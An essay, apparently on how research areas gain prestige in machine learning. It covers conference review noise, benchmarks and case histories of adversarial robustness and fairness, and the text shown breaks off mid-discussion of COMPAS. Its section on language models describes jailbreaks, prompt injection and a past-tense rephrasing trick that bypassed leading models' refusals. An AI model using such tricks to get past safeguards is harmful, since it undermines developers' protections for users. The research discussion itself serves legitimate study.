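# How research areas gain prestige in machine learning, and what this means for AI safety

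## How recognition is given out in machine learning

The prestige of a research area is how highly researchers in the field rate work in it. In machine learning, the branch of computer science whose programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, prestige shows in which papers the selective conferences accept, which papers win prizes and whom the leading departments hire. An area's prestige can change. In 2010, few machine learning researchers studied whether a model treats groups of people fairly or how an attacker might fool a model. Both are now ordinary subjects for papers and professorships.

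AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce serious harm from AI systems, and alignment is the part that tries to make those systems pursue the goals and values people intend. Some alignment topics are now well regarded in machine learning, while others have little standing, and some researchers and funders are trying to raise the status of the latter. They can set up a conference track, publish a shared test, endow an award, create a position or give out grants. Each of these is a lever, something people can deliberately change to raise an area's status. Fields that grew tended to acquire most of these levers at some point, so listing a successful field's prizes and venues doesn't show which of them helped.

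### From preprint to job

Researchers usually post a machine learning paper as a preprint on a public server such as arXiv before it is reviewed. Colleagues share it on social media and often start building on it immediately. The authors also submit it to a conference. Conferences confer the prestige in machine learning that journals do in most sciences, and three general ones count most for careers: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Three or four reviewers usually score each submission, the authors reply, the reviewers discuss, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends a decision. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) collected public records for 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The conference accepted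 11,213 of them (31%), and authors withdrew another 7,474.

Conference organisers pick a few accepted papers for talks and fewer still for best-paper awards. A conference may also have separate tracks, each with its own call for papers, reviewers or criteria. Workshops are one-day meetings attached to the conference. Their papers get light review and do little for a career, though new topics often appear there first.

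Citations then accumulate over several years. A hiring committee with hundreds of applicants cannot read all their work, so it relies on main-conference papers, citation counts and the names of advisers and departments. A student who spends three years on a topic that reviewers at these conferences reject has little to show the committee, however good the work.

### Measuring the status of an area

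Sociologists have long ranked whole sciences against one another. Schlenker (2020), in *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics*, found no study that ranked the subfields of a single science, and carried one out using 247,677 articles published between 1984 and 2016 in about 140 leading mathematics journals. Schlenker reasoned that any subfields mathematicians value more should make up a larger share of the work at the best departments and in the best journals than elsewhere. Because the study compares shares, a subfield does not score highly just by being big.

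Algebraic geometry, which in Schlenker's category includes number theory, ranked highest. It made up about 17% of publications at Ivy League universities and about 8% at departments ranked 101 to 300. The three most selective journals also favoured it, as did the committees that award the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The committees had never awarded the medal for work in statistics or numerical mathematics. The agreement between these measures is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because Schlenker ranked most departments by how much they published in highly cited journals, so the department ranking partly repeats the journal ranking. The Ivy League group doesn't have this problem, since Schlenker picked its members by name.

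The obvious explanations for the ranking failed:

- **Usefulness.** The most applied subfields had the lowest status.
- **Funding.** Agencies tend to prefer applied work, so departments chasing grants would have favoured the low-status subfields.
- **Citations.** In 2020 the tenth most cited scholar listing algebraic geometry as a speciality on Google Scholar had 10,156 citations. The tenth in statistics had 166,049.
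- **Jobs.** A quick search of advertised posts turned up more openings in statistics and numerical analysis than in algebraic geometry.
- **Consensus.** Sociologists often explain the ranking of whole sciences by how far their members agree on what is true, but mathematicians agree almost everywhere, because every paper has to contain a proof.

Schlenker's own proposal is "focus", which a subfield has if it is organised around a small number of important questions, its researchers know most of them, and they agree that progress on any of them would be valuable. As a rough measure, Schlenker counted how often the word "conjecture" appears in the database entries for a subfield's papers. It appeared in more than 15% of entries in algebraic geometry and hardly any in statistics. In probability theory, the share was rising along with the subfield's status. This evidence is only suggestive. Schlenker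 grants that nobody can measure focus directly, and the argument is somewhat circular, since Fields Medals tend to go to people who settle famous questions.

The same data help distinguish status from size, fashion and progress, which are easily confused with it. By 2013–2016 partial differential equations was the largest subfield in the database, with 17.6% of papers against 8.1% for algebraic geometry, yet its specialists were still less common at top departments than at lower-ranked ones. Schlenker describes a fashionable field as one that promises large, quick results and so attracts people and money, and gives deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) as the example. Progress can even work against status. Differential geometers proved several of their central conjectures between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, and the subfield's standing fell over much of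 that period. Schlenker suggests that the subfield lost focus, though only two of its five branches declined in standing.

It is unclear how much of this applies to machine learning. Schlenker chose mathematics partly because money matters less there than in experimental sciences. Machine learning researchers need expensive computers, and companies compete to hire them, so funding and jobs may affect an area's status more than they do in mathematics. Focus does have a fairly close counterpart. Machine learning has few famous conjectures, and the questions that everyone knows and agrees to care about are usually posed as benchmarks.

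### Why benchmarks carry so much weight

A benchmark is a shared dataset or task with a score, which researchers use to compare methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break it into four parts: a problem that states what a model must predict, a dataset split into one portion for training and another for testing, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark the problem is to say which digit, from 0 to 9, a small grey image of handwriting shows. For a model *f* and a test set *D* of images *x* with correct answers *y*, the error is an average over the test set:

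error(*f*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)

where the loss is 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one. Current methods reach 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes in the 10,000 test images.

Researchers can settle arguments quickly with a benchmark score. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, contrast this with what they call organic evaluation, the way most sciences reach agreement. A few reviewers accept a paper, and over the following years other researchers take it up or ignore it, weighing its novelty, cost, robustness and theoretical interest. This process did not work for artificial intelligence from the 1950s to the 1980s. Rival schools could not agree on what intelligence was or on who was making progress, and the field eventually lost its funding.

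Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 researchers and officials, trace the change to the US military's research agency, DARPA. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager there, proposed that teams working on speech recognition compete for grants by transcribing a recording they had not heard. The team that transcribed the most words correctly would win the money, and every team would have to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, set a system of hand-written linguistic rules against a statistical model that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams took part.

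In this case, the benchmark came before the field's prestige. Speech recognition had received little funding for most of the preceding fifteen years, and similar competitions later spread to text retrieval and computer vision. But DARPA introduced the benchmark and the grant together, so we can't tell from this case what effect a benchmark has without funding.

Over the following decades, Koch and Peterson write, a state-of-the-art score became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major venues. They also describe a drawback of this standard, using the example of AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. In their analysis of 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, work on neural networks took off in 2013 while rival methods stagnated. When contributions are judged by score, the safest career move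 is to slightly improve the leading method. Koch and Peterson also give faster computer chips and larger datasets a large share of the credit for AlexNet's win.

Researchers still criticise this system. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that reviewers judge experimental work by a single number and theoretical work by the strength of theorems about idealised models, and that they apply a "complexity premium", mistaking large and elaborate work for deep work. On this account, a simple experiment that isolates why a method works is hard to publish at a main conference. Diaz-Rodriguez is making an argument about incentives and does not measure how often this happens.

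Benchmark scores also support only limited conclusions. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model's test error supports a claim about its performance on new data of the same kind, provided the test data are numerous, independently drawn and kept apart from training. Researchers need further assumptions, and evidence for them, to conclude that the field is getting better at recognising images in general. An area can therefore gain papers and prestige from a benchmark while it remains unclear how much progress anyone has made on the underlying problem.

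Few benchmarks reach that position. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues used records from the community-run website Papers With Code to study how often papers used each dataset in 133 research tasks. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which here is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and approaches 1 if every paper uses the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, close to that of income in South Africa (0.63), and after adjusting for the size and age of tasks, they estimated a rise of 0.113 since 2015. A shortage of new datasets does not explain this. In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use were made for that task, but in more than half, at least 57.8% of use went to datasets borrowed from other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on image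 generation tested their models on a dataset built for it. This matters to people who want to use benchmarks to recruit researchers into AI safety, because the figures suggest that most new benchmarks attract few users.

### How much of acceptance is luck

Hiring committees rely most on main-conference acceptance, and NeurIPS has twice tested how reliable it is. In 2014 the organisers had two committees independently review 166 papers, a tenth of the submissions. In 2021 they repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports the second experiment and compares it with the first.

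Interpreting the results requires knowing how often two committees would disagree if they picked papers by lottery. Suppose each accepts a share *a* of papers at random. The probability that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it is *a*(1 − *a*), and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). In 2021 the acceptance rate was 22.7%, so committees choosing by lottery would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers, compared with none for perfectly consistent committees.

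| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, expected from a lottery | 75% | 77.3% |

Reviewing in 2021 thus removed about a third of the disagreement that a lottery would have produced. The two committees disagreed on 23% of the 882 papers, and most of their agreement was about rejections. They agreed on rejecting 580 papers and on accepting only 99. Of the 401 acceptances they made between them, 203 were for papers the other committee rejected, so about half of the accepted list would change if the conference ran its review again. A rejected paper had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other committee. The organisers of the 2014 experiment likewise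 concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Seven years later, they found no correlation between the accepted papers' scores and their citations, and they urged the community to put less weight on top conference publications when judging individual researchers.

The slight improvement from 2014 to 2021 means little, because with only 166 papers the 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from 19.2% to 32.6%. Growth had not visibly made reviewing worse, either. Huang found similar results for ICLR by separating the variation in public review scores into paper quality and reviewer noise, then simulating two committees for each paper. The estimated disagreement was 20–25% from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. When checked against the 2021 experiment, the method somewhat overestimated how consistent reviewers were, so the true disagreement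 may be higher. Beygelzimer and colleagues expect that making a conference more selective would make the outcome more arbitrary.

Luck on this scale affects individual researchers much more than research areas. Even if acceptance at 22.7% were a pure lottery, the acceptance rate would vary by only about two percentage points from year to year for an area with 400 submissions, but by about thirteen for a student with ten. An area's share of the main conferences is therefore a steadier measure than any one career, though it can still be biased. If most reviewers consider a topic unserious, both committees will reject papers on it, and their shared prejudice will appear as agreement in the experiment's results.

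### The Matthew effect

Early luck also compounds. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the tendency of already recognised scientists to get more credit than others for similar work. He called it the "Matthew effect", after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have being given more. It operates in citations because researchers find papers largely through other papers, so more people see, and might cite, a paper that already has many citations. Suppose that new citations go to papers in proportion to those they already have. If one paper has 20 and another has 10, the first can expect 20 of their next 30 citations and the second 10. The gap doubles from 10 to 20, though neither paper has improved. If the original gap arose because one committee accepted the first paper and another rejected the second, the later difference in reputation is due to chance.

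Dataset use is a good indicator of how recognition is distributed, since researchers who use a dataset normally cite the paper that introduced it. Koch and colleagues examined 43,140 such uses and found that more than half involved datasets from just twelve institutions. The Gini coefficient across institutions had risen above 0.80. For technical reasons, they left out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two very popular collections of small images. With those included, seven institutions would have accounted for the majority. They propose the Matthew effect as the cause. Researchers gain credibility by competing on a well-known benchmark, their work makes the benchmark better known, and the institution behind it gains recognition too. They also raise a simpler explanation, that large datasets are expensive and few institutions can pay for them, but their data cannot distinguish between the two.

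Under both explanations, a benchmark, workshop or prize does more for an area when people with standing launch it, and a marginal area has few of these people. For this reason, Koch and colleagues doubt that rewarding people for making datasets is enough by itself to widen the range of datasets in use, and they call for substantial funding to help less wealthy institutions build good ones.

### Too many papers

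All these signals depend on reviewers having time to read, and the number of papers has grown very fast. ICLR had 489 submissions in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose conference covers all of AI, reports nearly 29,000 submissions to the main technical track of its January 2026 meeting, from more than 75,000 authors (AAAI, 2026). About 23,000 remained after compliance checks, nearly twice as many as the year before. To handle them, the organisers enlarged the programme committee to over 28,000 people, almost three times its previous size, so most members had not served the year before.

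Theoretical computer science, a neighbouring field, has begun to change its rules in response to AI. In 2026 the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of its leading conferences, offered authors feedback on their drafts from a tool built on Google's Gemini model, as part of its *Experimental Program*. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC 2027 program committee (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the committee's experimental rules, nobody may submit more than five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

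## Adversarial robustness: a precise problem, thousands of papers and slow progress

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. A model is adversarially robust if it still answers correctly on such inputs. Research on the problem began with spam filters in 2004 and remained a speciality of computer security for about ten years. It then spread quickly through machine learning, and there are now more than 16,000 papers on it and closely related attacks. Many of the defences in those papers turned out not to work.

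### From spam filters to deep networks

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and by Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, on how spammers could get past filters that learn from examples. The filters were linear, meaning that each word raises or lowers a message's spam score by a fixed amount. If a filter blocks everything above 5, a spammer whose message scores 6 can get it through by misspelling one word worth 2, and the message will still be readable.

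In 2006 Barreno and colleagues considered the security of machine learning more broadly and distinguished attacks that corrupt the training data from attacks that alter the inputs to a trained model. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007, and the journal *Machine Learning* followed with a special issue. Another workshop, AISec, reached its tenth edition in 2017. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues described a general way to evade a trained classifier by following its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input change the model's output fastest.

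In late 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep networks for recognising objects had the same weakness. They could change a photograph so slightly that a person saw no difference, and the network would give it the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues published a much faster attack in 2014, and in 2017 Madry and colleagues gave the problem the mathematical form that most later work has used. By the end of 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers from the preceding two years. They complained that many of these dated the field to 2014 and rediscovered what security researchers already knew.

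The same idea attracted few people before 2014, even though the field had held workshops and published a special issue years earlier. A more plausible explanation than a lack of venues is that the early work used methods that were going out of fashion and concerned spam and malware, where everyone expected an opponent to adapt. Szegedy and colleagues found the flaw in deep networks shortly after AlexNet had made them the most prestigious method in machine learning. The flaw also interested people who didn't work on security. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers first treated adversarial examples as a security bug and later as a sign that networks process images very differently from people. Images also made the problem easier to state, because it is easy to measure how much a pixel has changed but hard to define which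 changes leave a spam message useful to the spammer. These changes all came within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from the history how much each one contributed.

### The formal problem

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Most of this research uses the CIFAR-10 images, which fall into ten categories. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. They range from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1.

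An attacker adds a change δ to an image *x*. Researchers most often measure δ by the largest change to any single number in the image, called the ℓ∞ norm and written ‖δ‖∞, and require it to be at most a limit ε. The images within that limit form a "norm ball" around *x*. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, so the attacker can move each of an image's 3,072 color values, which run from 0 to 255, by up to 8. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because it cannot go below 0. Each change is at most about 3% of the scale and is hard to see. But each value has up to 17 options, so the ball can contain up to roughly 10^3,780 images, which is too many to check one by one.

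Such small changes do damage because their effects add up. Suppose a linear model scores an image by multiplying each of its 3,072 numbers by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and summing the results. An attacker can lower every number with a positive weight by 8/255 and raise every number with a negative weight by the same amount. The score then falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, which may well be enough to change the answer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for much the same reason, because they behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly.

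Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make a model's average loss on the training data small. Madry and colleagues instead minimised the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the objective as:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

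Here *y* is the correct label and *f*θ is the model. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, moves each of the 3,072 numbers a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any number that has moved further than ε from its original value, and repeats. With steps of 2/255, a number reaches the 8/255 limit after four steps in the same direction. In adversarial training, the model trains on the images this attack produces until it classifies them correctly.

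Researchers score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. They had almost everything they needed for a conference paper: one number to improve, datasets that every laboratory already had, and models small enough that experiments needed little computing power. They could also publish attacks on each new defence, and a successful attack was a reason to propose another defence.

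But robust accuracy is less trustworthy than an ordinary benchmark score. Anyone who runs the same model on the same test images will get the same test error, whereas robust accuracy depends on how well someone searched for adversarial examples. A poor search misses some of them and makes the model look more robust than it is, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one and can fall whenever somebody invents a better attack. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

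### Broken defences

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine defences at the ICLR 2018 conference that were claimed, without a mathematical proof, to withstand a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the model.

Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples still exist for these defences, but the gradient no longer leads the attacker to them. For example, a defence might clean up each image with a function *g* before passing it to the classifier *f*. If *g* rounds its output or makes some other abrupt change, *f*(*g*(*x*)) has no useful gradient and the standard attack fails. Because *g*(*x*) looks almost the same as *x*, Athalye and colleagues could run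 the image through *g* as usual but compute the gradient as if *g* left it unchanged. This gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to follow over many steps. Where a defence altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, reducing accuracy to 0% for four defences and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training did not depend on obfuscated gradients, and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at essentially the 8/255 limit. ICML gave the paper a best-paper award in 2018, so researchers could win one of the field's highest honours by showing that published work was wrong.

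Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that authors could check for themselves:

- A single-step attack works better than one that takes many steps.
- An attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on ε, when it could simply replace the whole image.

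Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen newer defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. By then nearly all authors evaluated their defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence, up from almost none in 2017 and about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended model. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Authors had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues contacted each defence's authors, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

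Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so their result doesn't show what share of all published defences fail. But all thirteen had passed review at a main conference, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that later attacks bypassed more than 50 defences from leading venues.

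In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the 2020 study, Carlini (2020) offered three reasons why reviewers kept accepting broken defences. Defences are difficult to evaluate, especially for people without training in security. Each of the main conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the number of qualified reviewers. And authors had little reason to be thorough, because someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

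The shortage of expert reviewers can let flawed defences through even if it affects few papers. Suppose a conference receives 50 flawed defences, and each has a 5% chance of going to reviewers who all lack the expertise to spot the flaw. The probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Carlini added that reviewers expected impressive results against every kind of attack, and rejected papers that made a modest claim about a restricted one. In Carlini's view, this favoured defences that were incorrect. The earlier experiments on NeurIPS found that reviewers were fairly good at recognising poor papers, but finding the flaw in a broken defence takes days of attacking it.

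### Guidelines, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers tried to fix this in several ways. In 2019 Carlini and many collaborators published detailed advice on how to test a defence. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their paper partly as a tutorial, recording for each of the thirteen defences what they suspected, what they tried and what finally worked. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence with no settings for the user to adjust. One of the four does not use gradients, which helps to expose defences that merely obscure gradients. According to *RobustBench*, a large study with AutoAttack found that almost all of the original evaluations it checked had overstated robustness.

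Later in 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public leaderboard, RobustBench, on top of AutoAttack. It excludes models that use randomness or have no usable gradient. These exclusions respond to an objection from Tramèr and colleagues, who hold that nobody can automate adaptive attacks because each defence needs its own. Croce and colleagues agree that adaptive attacks are valuable, but argue that a standard test is accurate enough for most models if the benchmark excludes the ones that are hard to evaluate. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks on any entry.

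These measures seem to have helped. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the guidelines with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that get attention, though it doesn't measure the effect. But broken defences still appear. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cut a recent defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 62% to 11%. They also had to correct their own first report, because a bug had let their attack make changes ten times larger than the rules allowed.

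The leaderboard also shows how much progress there has been. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from 47% for the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues to about 66% in late 2020 and 75.28% now. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the current record with the kind of small improvement that benchmarks reward, adding a step to the previous leader that raised its score by 1.57 points from 73.71%. The method takes an adversarially trained network and replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit.

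This was still the top entry when Bunzel (2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026 for *VanillaBench*, and none of the 98 models in the category dated from after 2024. The leading model classifies 9,360 of the 10,000 test images correctly without an attack and 7,528 under attack. The best ordinary model gets 9,950 right without an attack, so robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On those images, the 98 robust models are on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model. The gap is 7.6 points when Bunzel compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, though for more than half of the robust models the match is only approximate. Papers on robustness rarely report such a comparison.

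Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that RobustBench tests each model at only one size of change (ε), although a model that leads at 8/255 may fall behind at 12/255. When they varied ε, nearly every defence changed rank, and under another common measure of distance 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models they studied moved by at least five places. They also point out that AutoAttack does not show how close it has come to the worst case. They compared it with the best result from a large pool of attacks, using an index in which 100% means it did equally well over the whole range of ε. For the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack scored above 98% on all 30 models, which is fairly reassuring for the headline scores, though the rankings remain more doubtful.

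### How the field grew

The best record of the field's size is Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples. A reading guide by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, put the total at more than 1,000 papers. In 2023 Mangal and colleagues expected the total to pass 8,000 by 2024. The list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list, finding another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, or about eight a day.

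The two counts are not quite comparable. The Waseda group selects papers with a classifier trained on the original list and keeps any rated at least 40% likely to belong. The newer entries include many papers on attacks against language models and on corrupted training data. Still, the literature is clearly growing at least as fast as before, while the record on its best-known benchmark has not improved for two years.

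The workshops came first, and for years the field stayed small. It began to grow once the problem concerned deep networks and researchers could score their work on existing image datasets. In that sense a shared benchmark preceded the growth, though nobody had created it to promote robustness, and the field gained it at the same time as a much more prestigious subject. The ICML award, the guidelines and RobustBench can't have started the growth, because papers were already plentiful when they appeared.

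Those later levers did improve quality. The clearest evidence is that almost no defence papers used adaptive testing in 2017 and nearly all did in 2020, while outsiders were publishing attacks and advice. The failure of all thirteen defences in 2020 shows the limits of that change. Authors had learned that reviewers expected an adaptive attack before most of them had learned to carry out a good one. AutoAttack and RobustBench helped by giving every paper a reasonably strong test that its authors could not weaken.

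### Does the problem carry over to language models?

Much of the field has now moved from image classifiers to large language models. Researchers study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026), a position paper at ICML, argues that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than robustness in image classifiers, and warns that another decade of work may produce little. Carlini and Tramèr, who had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers, are among the coauthors.

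Schwinn and colleagues reached similar conclusions independently. The two papers contrast the old and new problems roughly as follows:

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | The model gives a wrong label | The model produces something "harmful", which has no formal definition |
| Limits on the attacker | No value may change by more than ε | Usually none; some attackers may also retrain the model |
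| Finding attacks | Follow the gradient | Often by hand, since text changes in whole words and gradients help less |
| Scoring | Count errors on a fixed test set | Often, ask another language model to judge the output |
| Access | Usually a published model that stays the same | Often a company's service that changes without notice |

These difficulties make each other worse. If a defence filters harmful output with a model similar to the one that judges the results, it can score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. If people find better attacks than programs do, an automatic test in the style of AutoAttack will overestimate robustness. Rando and colleagues base the claim that people find better attacks on a comparison from 2024, and automated attackers may have improved since, though that would not solve the problem of definition.

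Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views. One is that the field seems to be making progress, since newer models are harder to jailbreak than older ones. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but say that most models still fail against the worst ones, and that rare failures will matter more as models become more capable. Another view is that the field has just moved from toy problems to real ones, which are messier. They don't dispute that real vulnerabilities deserve attention, and say that demonstrating one can be worthwhile even if nobody can define the harm exactly. They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a practical danger or to advance scientific understanding. For papers that aim to advance understanding, they favour narrow, formal problems like the norm ball.

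The norm ball describes real attackers poorly. Critics have long said that it is too narrow, because real attackers can put a sticker on a road sign or change the colours of a picture, and too generous, because it gives the attacker control of every pixel. Mangal and colleagues defended it in 2023 as a minimal requirement for using models where security matters. They argue that no one has managed to define formally when two images mean the same thing, but that any sensible definition would treat two nearly identical images alike.

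The argument works if the attacker can make small changes to every pixel. An attacker who can also make other changes will still succeed whenever small changes are enough, so a model that fails inside the ball is unsafe. A model that is safe inside the ball may still fail when someone changes the colours. And if the attacker can only place stickers on objects, robustness inside the ball may be neither sufficient nor necessary. Rando and colleagues likewise call robustness inside the ball necessary but not sufficient, so they disagree with Mangal and colleagues about the norm ball less than the title of the position paper might suggest.

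Another advantage of the norm ball, according to Mangal and colleagues, is that it allows proofs. A certified defence comes with a procedure that approves a prediction only if no image within ε would change it. No later attack can overturn that guarantee, so certification would end the cycle of defences and attacks for the cases it covers. But certification takes a lot of computation. Methods that certify by adding random noise need so many samples that researchers typically test them on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images. Mangal and colleagues concede that few practitioners use certified defences and that the practical impact of the research is unclear. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no existing defence combines proofs, practical robustness and the ability to work on large models.

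Schwinn and colleagues propose finding similarly well-defined problems for language models. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect easily, before trying to measure harm in general. Or they could train a model to reveal a secret key only if the user enters a particular hidden phrase. The attacker's goal would then be exact and known to be achievable, and researchers wouldn't need a judge. Schwinn and colleagues also want leaderboards, and more work on openly available models that don't change between papers.

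They acknowledge that simple problems can mislead. For example, people discovered that rephrasing a forbidden request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models, which automatic attacks on a simplified task had not revealed. Language models may also allow defences that image classifiers did not, such as separate filters that check the prompt and the reply, and a benchmark that tests only the model would miss these.

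Schwinn and colleagues doubt that outside researchers will expose bad defences for language models as they did for images. Tramèr and three coauthors broke thirteen image defences in about two months, using small models and attacks that were already well known. Testing a defence for a language model takes far more computing power and a lot of manual work, so fewer people have the resources or much incentive to do it.

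## Fairness: from a workshop to a separate conference

Fairness research studies whether a model treats some groups worse than others, for example when a bank uses it to approve loans or a court uses it to assess defendants. It grew over roughly the same years as research on adversarial examples, and theorists again found precise problems to work on. But fairness is also a legal and social question, and in 2018 researchers from several disciplines started their own conference. It joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in 2019 and is now called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

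### Scattered papers, then a workshop

Around 2008 a few data-mining researchers began to study how programs that learn from past decisions also learn to discriminate. Many tested their methods on Adult, a public dataset of 1994 US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists at least seven papers from 2009 to 2012 that did this, and Toon Calders or Faisal Kamiran was an author of six of them. The area therefore had a shared dataset years before it had many researchers. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on the blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil recalls leaving a job at an internet company in 2011 to study these questions and knowing of nobody else who was working on them.

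In December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised a one-day workshop at NeurIPS in Montreal called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (FAT/ML). Earlier that year, President Obama had called for a 90-day review of big data. The resulting White House report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it, and called for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination". In the workshop abstract, Hardt and Barocas presented it as an answer to that call. They also told machine learning researchers that these problems could lend themselves to "novel computational solutions", and asked which formal definitions of fairness would be meaningful.

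O'Neil attended and described the talks. Michael Tschantz reported an experiment with simulated web users who differed only in sex. Google showed the "men" far more advertisements for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. Sorelle Friedler explained that a program for sorting CVs can discriminate by race even if its data doesn't include race, because postcodes and other details contain much of the same information. As one remedy, she and two colleagues suggested ranking candidates within their own group and using only that rank.

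### A disputed risk score

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black people and 48% of white people as low risk.

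Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

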